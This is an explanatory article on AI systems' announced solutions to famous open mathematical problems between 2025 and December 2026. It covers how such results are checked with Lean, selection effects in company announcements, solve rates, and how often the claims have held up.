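# What AI Solutions to Famous Mathematical Problems Tell Forecasters About Research-Level Reasoning

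## What is claimed when an AI solves an open problem, and what do forecasters want to know?

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about geometry that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of dots is placed on a flat sheet. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots and a unit of one inch. Nine dots in a line form eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid forms twelve. Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better than a simple grid, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. Nobody found a much better arrangement for almost eighty years. Then, according to OpenAI (2026), an internal general-purpose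 model that the company was running on a collection of Erdős's problems produced arrangements that beat the grid by a margin that grows with the number of dots. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof.

The result is one of a rapid series. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes those problems as puzzles with known answers. Sixteen months later came an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers and perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) dates its announcement to 20 November 2026. People who forecast AI progress follow such news because if AI systems can do original research in mathematics, they may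 soon do it in other fields, including the research that produces better AI. OpenAI made this connection in May, when it wrote that AI was about to take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research".

### How mathematicians settle a question

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known published answer, whether many people have looked for one or few have. That difference in attention matters for the Erdős problems, the more than 1,000 questions that Erdős left behind and that the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned, according to the news site The Decoder, that these problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Many of the easier ones never had a serious attempt, so a problem may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody worked on it. Several times, an AI system has also "solved"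 a problem listed as open, and someone has then found the solution in an older publication.

A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. It is usually settled by a proof or a counterexample. A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted assumptions to the statement and covers every case. A counterexample is a case in which the statement fails, and one is enough to refute it. Some counterexamples are concrete objects that a reader can test directly. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented one to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, and said he had discovered it using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Erdős's unit distance conjecture, however, was about what happens as the number of dots grows without limit, so refuting it took an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that they contain enough pairs one unit apart.

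Mathematicians normally accept a proof by reading it. The author writes it in ordinary mathematical prose, specialists look for gaps, and a journal's referees do so again more formally. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a longer process in which someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians digest it and, much later, work it into the textbooks. The early stages went quickly for the unit distance proof. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the argument, and he was soon convinced. He and eight others then published a simplified version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026). Victor Wang, one of the nine, thought the checking had gone smoothly because the digested argument fits into a few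 pages. He suspected that people would have been less willing to spend the time if it had been somewhat longer.

Lean offers a way around that bottleneck. It is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a proof so that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language is called formalization. A proof that passes the check is correct, however unreadable. A human still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and see which earlier theorems, if any, the formalization assumes. The choice of what to assume can greatly affect the length of a formalization, as it did for the unit distance proof. OpenAI's manuscript ran to 18 pages. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines that assumes two theorems from the older literature. Another version, according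 to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it derived from first principles a deep result that the manuscript cites.

The confirmation rate is the share of announced results that later checking upholds as correct, new and as stated. Lean can check correctness, but establishing that a result is new requires a literature search, and whether it holds as stated can depend on a single word. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an Erdős problem that uses the term "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another. The question remains open under a third meaning, although the website now marks the problem as solved.

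### A true result, an ability and a trend

When people read that AI has solved a famous problem, they tend to believe that the result is true, that the system can solve similar problems, and that such abilities are growing fast. Checking the proof settles only whether the result is true.

The belief about ability implies that the system would succeed on similar problems, or at least succeed again on the same one. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes the successes as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. They don't show how often it does. Tao makes a similar point by writing the claim as a template, in which *some* AI tools will, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, accomplish *some* research tasks in *some* fields with *some* rate of success. Two people who agree that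 "AI can do research mathematics" may still disagree about almost all of these details.

Repeated attempts make the difference visible. When Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra several tries at certain Erdős problems, with varying budgets and set-ups, the model disproved problem 74 in six attempts out of six but proved problem 548 in only one out of three. Had a company announced one solution to each, the two announcements would have looked the same. (OpenAI did go back to the unit distance problem after verifying the proof and measured how often its models solved it with different amounts of test-time compute, the computing spent while a model works on a problem.)

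Judgments of ability also depend on the kind of solution, even when either kind would settle the problem. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and one of the nine commentators, misunderstood a colleague and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it had proved Erdős wrong. He thought that proving Erdős right would have required a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say that this had happened.

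Measuring an AI's ability requires a solve rate, which is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. The rate depends on the problem set and the budget, so both must be stated. On Epoch AI's list of 68 open conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, with one attempt and a $300 budget per problem. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, the same model solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

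Forecasters are most interested in claims about a capability trend, which is the change over time in what the best AI systems can do under comparable conditions. A run of true results can look like a trend when there is none. Suppose a company's model solves 1% of the open problems it attempts. In the first year, the company runs it on 100 problems and announces one solution. In the second year, it runs the same model on 4,000 similar problems and announces 40. Lean accepts every proof, but the number of announced solutions has risen fortyfold only because the company tried forty times as many problems.

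The 1% in this example is plausible. Early in 2026, when individual solutions to Erdős problems were attracting wide attention, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a database of AI attempts showed a success rate of one to two percent. Announcements can also make progress look slower than it is, as when a company holds back a much better model for a year. Nor do they show when models first became able to prove the results that made news. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, nobody knows this because nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. An announcement gives only the latest possible date, since an older model might have managed the same proof if someone had asked it.

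### What a forecaster is trying to predict

Forecasters want to know when AI systems will do research unaided, in mathematics or elsewhere, or how likely this is by a given date. Part of this has already happened, since the unit distance model displayed research-level reasoning, meaning reasoning good enough to produce new results that specialists would publish. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

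"Unaided research" also includes choosing the question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt as saying that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on which a proof rests) is often much harder than proving them. A model that is given a finished conjecture has skipped that work. Mathematics may also be an easier setting for AI than most fields. OpenAI argues that a model able to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant ideas will also be useful in biology, physics and engineering. But the same announcement calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed because its problems are precise and its proofs can be checked. Problems in a laboratory science are much less precise, and their solutions are much harder to check.

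Filling in Tao's blanks turns a vague expectation into a claim that can turn out false. For example, a forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2028, a publicly available model will settle half of a list of open problems, chosen in advance, for under $1,000 each and with no human guidance.

The best evidence for such a question would come from fixing a list of problems before any model attempts them, giving every model the same budget, reporting all the attempts, and repeating the exercise as new models appear. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, the source of the 68 conjectures above, comes close. Bloom picked them from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within $300 and 72 hours. In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and its newer GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two solved problems are weak evidence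 of a trend, but the result is at least a difference between models under equal conditions.

Even a list like this is easy to misread once other people start working on it. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That 25% is not any single solver's success rate, because the 17 include solutions from the official runs, from Epoch AI's own extra attempts and from outsiders. The page does not record the outsiders' budgets or failures.

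### How an announcement falls short

A developer's announcement usually departs from this ideal at every point, even when the developer is honest. The developer chooses which problems to try, when to announce results and what to disclose. As Tao puts it, "successes are announced and failures are not." The result is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people report only successes, or only chosen problems.

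In May OpenAI did not say how many problems were in the collection it ran its model on. That number would be useful because the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come, in Litt's words, from "trawling through entire problem lists and solving some portion". On 1 August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean proofs and an estimate of what the successful searches had cost. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted the same day that there was no information on how many other problems had a similar amount spent on them without being solved. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, another of the nine commentators, had written in May that the unit distance result does not show all the times AI has produced a supposed proof that was wrong, and that mathematicians who use the models know about those failures mostly from personal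 experience.

Human choices can also come between a model's output and the published result. In February 2026 OpenAI took part in First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set research questions whose answers they had not yet published. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", and that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. These choices make its score hard to compare with anyone else's. Scientific American reported that OpenAI itself contacted the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, and that they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. This limits what outsiders can learn about how the model reached the proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the proof itself.

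The unit distance proof came from an unreleased model that outsiders cannot run, and the ten results of August came from an internal version of Astra, about a month before its release. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances, partly with research models that the public could not use. While a model stays private, nobody outside the company can test it on new problems or compare it with last year's model on the same problems.

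Some announcements do include the failures. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind, tried the company's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems and reported how it did on each. According to Quanta Magazine, the system improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October 2026, it also disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). From these figures a forecaster can roughly estimate one model's success rate on one list of problems, but measuring a trend would also require an earlier model's score on the same list.

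## What has been announced since 2025?

The announcements start with the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and, by December 2026, include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most of them are recent. OpenAI's announcement about unit distances came exactly six months before the Riemann proof, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls that period the craziest six months in the history of mathematics.

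Companies released most of the results in the table. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof in his own name. People outside the companies produced two more using publicly available models.

| Date | Problem and its age | Who announced it | Model | Checking at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (new contest questions with known answers) | OpenAI; Google DeepMind | Experimental, unreleased | Graders marked the written solutions |
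| 4 January 2026 | Erdős problem 728 (from before Erdős's death in 1996) | Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, outsiders | GPT-5.2 Pro, public | Lean |
| 20 May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture (1946) | OpenAI | Internal, unreleased | Nine outside mathematicians |
| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture (1939) | Alpöge, an Anthropic employee | Claude Fable 5, public | Any reader could test the counterexample |
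| 1 August 2026 | Ten problems, each without progress on the main question for at least a decade | OpenAI | Internal version of Astra, about a month before release | Lean |
| 10 August 2026 | Proven share of zeta zeros on the critical line, from 41.6% to 67.2% (a decades-old line of work) | Anthropic | Research version of Claude, unreleased | Two staff mathematicians, two outside experts, Lean |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes blow-up (a Millennium Prize Problem since 2000) | OpenAI | Internal, unreleased | Lean |
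| 6 October 2026 | 722 manuscripts, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (various ages) | OpenAI | Internal, unreleased | Lean for some results |
| 26 October 2026 | Local smoothing conjecture (1991) | OpenAI | OpenAI models | Lean |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis (1859) | Alpöge, an Anthropic employee | Claude, version not named | Lean |
| 23 November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP (1979) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Internal research version of Claude; an OpenAI model | Lean for both proofs |
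| 23 November 2026 | Minimum spanning trees in linear time (open for decades) | Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, outsiders | GPT-6.2 Astra, public | The three researchers checked it themselves |
| 4 December 2026 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (the remaining case since 1982) | OpenAI | Internal, unreleased | Lean for one counterexample |

### A school contest and the first Erdős problems

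Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access and worked for about as long as the students do. Former medalists graded its answers, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded the Google DeepMind model's answers.

Claims to have solved open problems came next. In October 2025, OpenAI staff mistakenly credited GPT-5 with solving Erdős problems whose solutions were already in print. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two friends in their early twenties began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 that December. Kevin Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price had studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. They noticed that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved,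 so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier. On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. (The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) Barreto had a second AI system, Aristotle, certify the proof, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

Larger efforts followed in January, when a team led by Google DeepMind reported solutions to four Erdős problems, along with forgotten published solutions to nine more. In May a second DeepMind team reported solutions to another nine problems. Barreto and Price joined Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others in a May paper that settled problem 1196, which concerns how large a set of whole numbers can be if none of them divides another, as in the set 2, 5, 9, 21. A few weeks before the unit distance announcement, most of the new solutions had still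 come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, rather than from companies with stronger internal models. This surprised Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website.

### Two famous conjectures with counterexamples

Erdős's unit distance conjecture implies that, for any fixed number δ above zero, n dots have fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs at distance one when n is large enough. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The conjecture covers arbitrarily large n, so even a δ this small refutes it. The factor n^0.014 is about 1.2 for a million dots and reaches 25 only when n is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

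The model found its arrangements with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this question. Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs, where a number can pair with itself, gives 19 different totals, while multiplying them gives 42 different products. Erdős thought that at least one of the two counts must always be very large. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than he expected, but the conjecture for whole numbers remained open.

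The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if this determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another rule of the same type will undo the first. Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, a rule that meets the condition but can't be undone, which refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions. A reader can check it by computing the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output.

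### Ten results on one day

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reproduces OpenAI's list of the ten problems, or groups of problems, behind its announcement of 1 August. The topics come from geometry, algebra, computing and the study of networks:

- Sphere packing: a new upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with many dimensions.
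- Error-correcting codes: a much lower ceiling on how many messages a code can contain if every pair of them must differ in a given number of places.
- Non-sofic groups. Mathematicians describe symmetries with objects called groups. They can approximate many of these by shuffles of finitely many things, and nobody knew whether this works for all groups. The model constructed one for which it fails.
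- Connes's rigidity conjecture, that one can recover certain groups from an algebra built out of them. The model disproved it.
- Arithmetic circuits: new minimums for the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a formula that became important again in November.
- Quantum parallel repetition. Two players who share quantum particles, but can't talk, play a game that they can't always win. If they play many rounds at once, their chance of winning them all shrinks exponentially.
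- The closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a high-dimensional grid nearest to a given location. The model proved that even quite rough answers are hard to compute. The problem is related to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.
- Ehrhart's volume conjecture: the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose center of mass is the only grid point inside it.
- Multicolor Ramsey numbers (Erdős problem 183). If every two people at a party are joined by a string in one of k colors, a large enough party must contain a triangle of a single color. The party size at which this becomes unavoidable grows faster than exponentially with k.
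- Two conjectures about how many links a network can have if it must avoid certain patterns (Erdős problems 146 and 180).

Some of these proofs extend recent human work. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of the quantum repetition theorem in 2016, and wrote that the model's proof starts where his paper left off.

OpenAI listed twelve formal statements from its Lean code that outsiders could compare with the 249 pages of mathematics. Noze pointed out that peer review had not begun. Alpöge then gave the same problems to Fable, without internet access, and reported within a day that Fable had solved five.

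### Navier–Stokes and who was first

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys them always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

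On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved in Lean that blow-ups occur. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the result means that in rare cases the equations fail to describe nature.

The announcement came amid an argument about credit, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes what each side said. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, posted that he and Alpöge had found a blow-up in the Euler equations. These describe a fluid without internal friction, and specialists regard them as a step toward Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress the previous week and then used their method on the full problem.

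Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this at a press briefing. He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently, by totally different means. He acknowledged that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, and that the model had developed the proof over the weekend, after the date Buckmaster gives for the news reaching OpenAI. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck said. His statement leaves open whether OpenAI chose the problem, or when to work on it, because it had heard that rivals were close.

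The method predates both efforts and was developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It is called forcing because an outside force pushes on the fluid. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock".

In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes a change in how researchers claim theorems, with both sides using Lean as a time-stamp before writing up a proof that people can follow. Buckmaster published three results with Lean proofs and held back a fourth, on a modified version of Navier–Stokes, because Lean had not finished checking it. On 20 November he and Alpöge announced a Navier–Stokes result that Williams describes as stronger than OpenAI's. It drew little attention because Alpöge posted the Riemann proof the same day.

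### The October releases

Mathematicians now call OpenAI's release of 6 October "The Drop". Counts of its results vary slightly because many of them fill several papers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives 377, five more than OpenAI's figure. Some results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues".

A catalogue on Fortnow's website, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists more than a hundred of these groups. One with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many rules, each of which links two unknowns so that fixing one determines the other. The conjecture holds that even if some solution satisfies almost every rule, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny fraction is as hard as the hardest problems in a large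 class known as NP. Computer scientists had already shown that, if this is true, the best known approximate methods for many practical problems can't be improved. Three researchers who had heard rumors of an AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first, according to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity*.

One of the other manuscripts in the release concerns how many colors are needed to color every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. It presents an argument by OpenAI's model that five are not enough, which would leave six or seven as the answer. Another lowers the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers to about n^2.25, from the previous record of about n^2.37. A third gives a way to multiply very long whole numbers slightly faster than most experts had thought possible.

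The release also covered parts of the Kakeya problem, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes as the question of how much space it takes to maneuver a needle in many directions. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled the standard three-dimensional version in 2025, and Wang won a Fields Medal largely for that work. One of OpenAI's manuscripts extended the result to four dimensions.

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's models proved a result that implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) announced that they had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves that spread through space can pile up into a sharp peak at a particular place and moment. Such peaks don't last, so a wave looks smoother averaged over a stretch of time than at its worst instant,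 and the conjecture states how much smoother. It also implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem about waves. The models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean by the next day. OpenAI published it on 26 October.

### From part of the zeros to all of them

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become less common among larger numbers, but irregularly. Bernhard Riemann discovered in 1859 that their exact distribution depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie inside a vertical strip, and Riemann conjectured that they are all on the line down its middle, called the critical line.

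The positions of the zeros determine how accurately a formula can predict the number of primes. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20. If all the zeros are on the line, a standard formula gives that number to within about 2 × 10^10, or roughly one part in a hundred million.

AI systems produced three results about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in 2026. The first came after an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line to 67.2%. Mathematicians had slowly raised that share to 41.6%. Claude combined a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The new bound still leaves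 almost a third of the zeros unaccounted for, and a single zero off the line would refute the hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof.

The October release contained the second result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It proves that all the zeros in the strip stay at least a fixed distance from its edges, which mathematicians had never managed to show, though it doesn't place any of them on the line. This guarantees much better predictions about primes. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. Lichtman called it "the most significant AI-for-math achievement so far, by quite a margin". Experts had expected a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the model used, described it as a surprising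 synthesis of well-known ideas.

That record stood for about six weeks. On 20 November Alpöge announced on his website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. The method also covers the generalized hypothesis, a similar statement about narrower groups of primes, such as those that end in 7. His argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler setting, where functions replace whole numbers. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof.

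Within hours, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Masullo had shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, according to Williams, so it isn't yet clear whether a human also solved the problem. Alpöge's proof is long and rough too, and people have only started to explain it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre when Thorne lectured on it in Cambridge on 1 December.

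### Limits of computation

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP and VNP are different. These are two classes of formulas, and the question comes down to comparing two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both multiply one number from each row, no two from the same column, in every possible way and add up the products, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

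The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large table quickly. Nobody knows similar shortcuts for the permanent, and the best known methods take about 2^n steps for a table with n rows, or roughly a billion for 30 rows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists using only addition and multiplication, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. "Fast" means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

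Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two proofs. Anthropic's shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's gives a weaker bound, with the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power n^k, which equals exp(k log n), but they are still far below 2^n. AI models had been working toward this for months. The August results included a bound of about n⁴ for a restricted type of calculation, and one of the October manuscripts gave a cubic bound for rewriting a permanent as a determinant.

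Two major AI companies published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the still unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The new proofs don't rule out fast methods for such problems, because ordinary computers can do more with ones and zeros than add and multiply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that resolving P versus NP would still need new mathematical ideas.

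AI also settled other questions about computing in the autumn. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. On 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he reported an AI proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. It means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs, which rules out one class of possible quantum speedups.

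The most striking result from outside the companies appeared on the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns on a map, given the cost of every possible road. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the size of the map. The best earlier method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it never matters in practice, but theorists had tried for decades to remove it. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified the proof and made it simpler and clearer. They do not sell a model themselves, and other researchers can use the one they used.

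### An exotic sphere in four dimensions

The latest entry, from 4 December, concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians define similar spheres in higher dimensions. Two spaces match continuously if one can stretch and bend the first into the second without tearing or gluing. They match smoothly if one can do this without creating any creases, in either direction. Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that every four-dimensional space with certain basic features of a sphere matches the ordinary sphere continuously. The conjecture was that such a space, if it is smooth, must also match it smoothly.

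An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, which can be matched to the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The model had to rule out every possible smooth matching, which mathematicians do by computing a quantity that smooth matching can't change and showing that it differs between the two spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the model did this in two ways and that Lean has checked only one, which uses objects called monopoles. The Lean theorem establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Lean has not checked the arguments in OpenAI's six papers that there are infinitely many.

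The other route uses "lasagna modules" to tell the spheres apart, which the model took from earlier work by Kim Morrison and two colleagues. Morrison is a former research mathematician who now works on Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison joked that this proof might be nonsense, since nobody had put it into Lean yet, and invited readers to have their own AIs do it.

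## How often do announced results hold up?

Almost all the results announced since 2025 still stand. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in its October 2026 release, and a claim about ten Erdős problems in October 2025 did not hold up. This record is hard to turn into a base rate because mathematicians have had little time to read most of the papers, and a result can be true without being what the announcement promised.

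The worst failure is a false proof. If nobody can repair it, the problem remains open. A proof can also be correct but answer a question that somebody had already answered in print. It can prove a slightly different statement from the one people meant, as could easily happen with the Erdős problem about "density". Sometimes a theorem is correct and new, but its central idea comes from an earlier paper that the authors don't mention. An announcement may also describe a full solution when the proof covers only part of the problem.

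These failures affect a forecast in different ways. A model that finds a known answer has shown it can search the literature, which is useful but isn't research-level reasoning. A missing citation doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it means the model had less to invent than its developer suggested.

| Announcement | Does the result stand? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems (October 2025) | Not as new results | The answers were already in print, and OpenAI staff deleted most of their posts |
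| Erdős problem 728 (January 2026) | Yes | Nobody found an earlier proof |
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Yes | Nine mathematicians published a simpler version |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Yes, in three or more dimensions | No known change |
| Ten results (1 August) | Yes | Complaints about credit; OpenAI reworded its claim; an audit repaired a reversed condition |
| Zeros on the critical line (August) | Yes | The Riemann proof superseded it |
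| Navier–Stokes blow-up (September) | Yes | Dispute over credit |
| 722 manuscripts (6 October) | All but three, so far | OpenAI revised 14 others and added citations to 13 |
| Local smoothing (October) | Yes | No known change |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Yes | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | Yes, with two separate proofs | No known change |
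| Minimum spanning trees (November) | No known objection | Only the three researchers' own check so far |
| Exotic spheres (December) | Yes for at least one sphere | The claim of infinitely many is not yet in Lean |

The confirmation rate depends heavily on what one counts. Twelve of these thirteen announcements (92%) held up fully or mostly. If one counts individual results and leaves out the October manuscripts, the rate drops to 67% (20 of 30), because the failed announcement covered ten problems. Including the manuscripts raises it to 98%. The table also contains only claims that attracted attention, so it omits mistakes that users of public models noticed before telling anyone.

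### Ten Erdős problems with published answers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before. He also reported partial results on another eleven, and said the problems had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website the list came from, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site marks a problem "open" when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI knew what the model had contributed, but he too had used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Weil's post soon disappeared, and the researchers admitted the mistake. Demis Hassabis, who runs rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

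Commentators disagreed about how much GPT-5 had still achieved. The columnist Parmy Olson (2025) was dismissive, writing in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet. For The Decoder, the real story was GPT-5's skill at finding relevant papers, especially where the literature is scattered and authors use different terms. Terence Tao saw such searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Nobody complained that the ten answers were wrong, and all of them may have been correct, but none was a new result.

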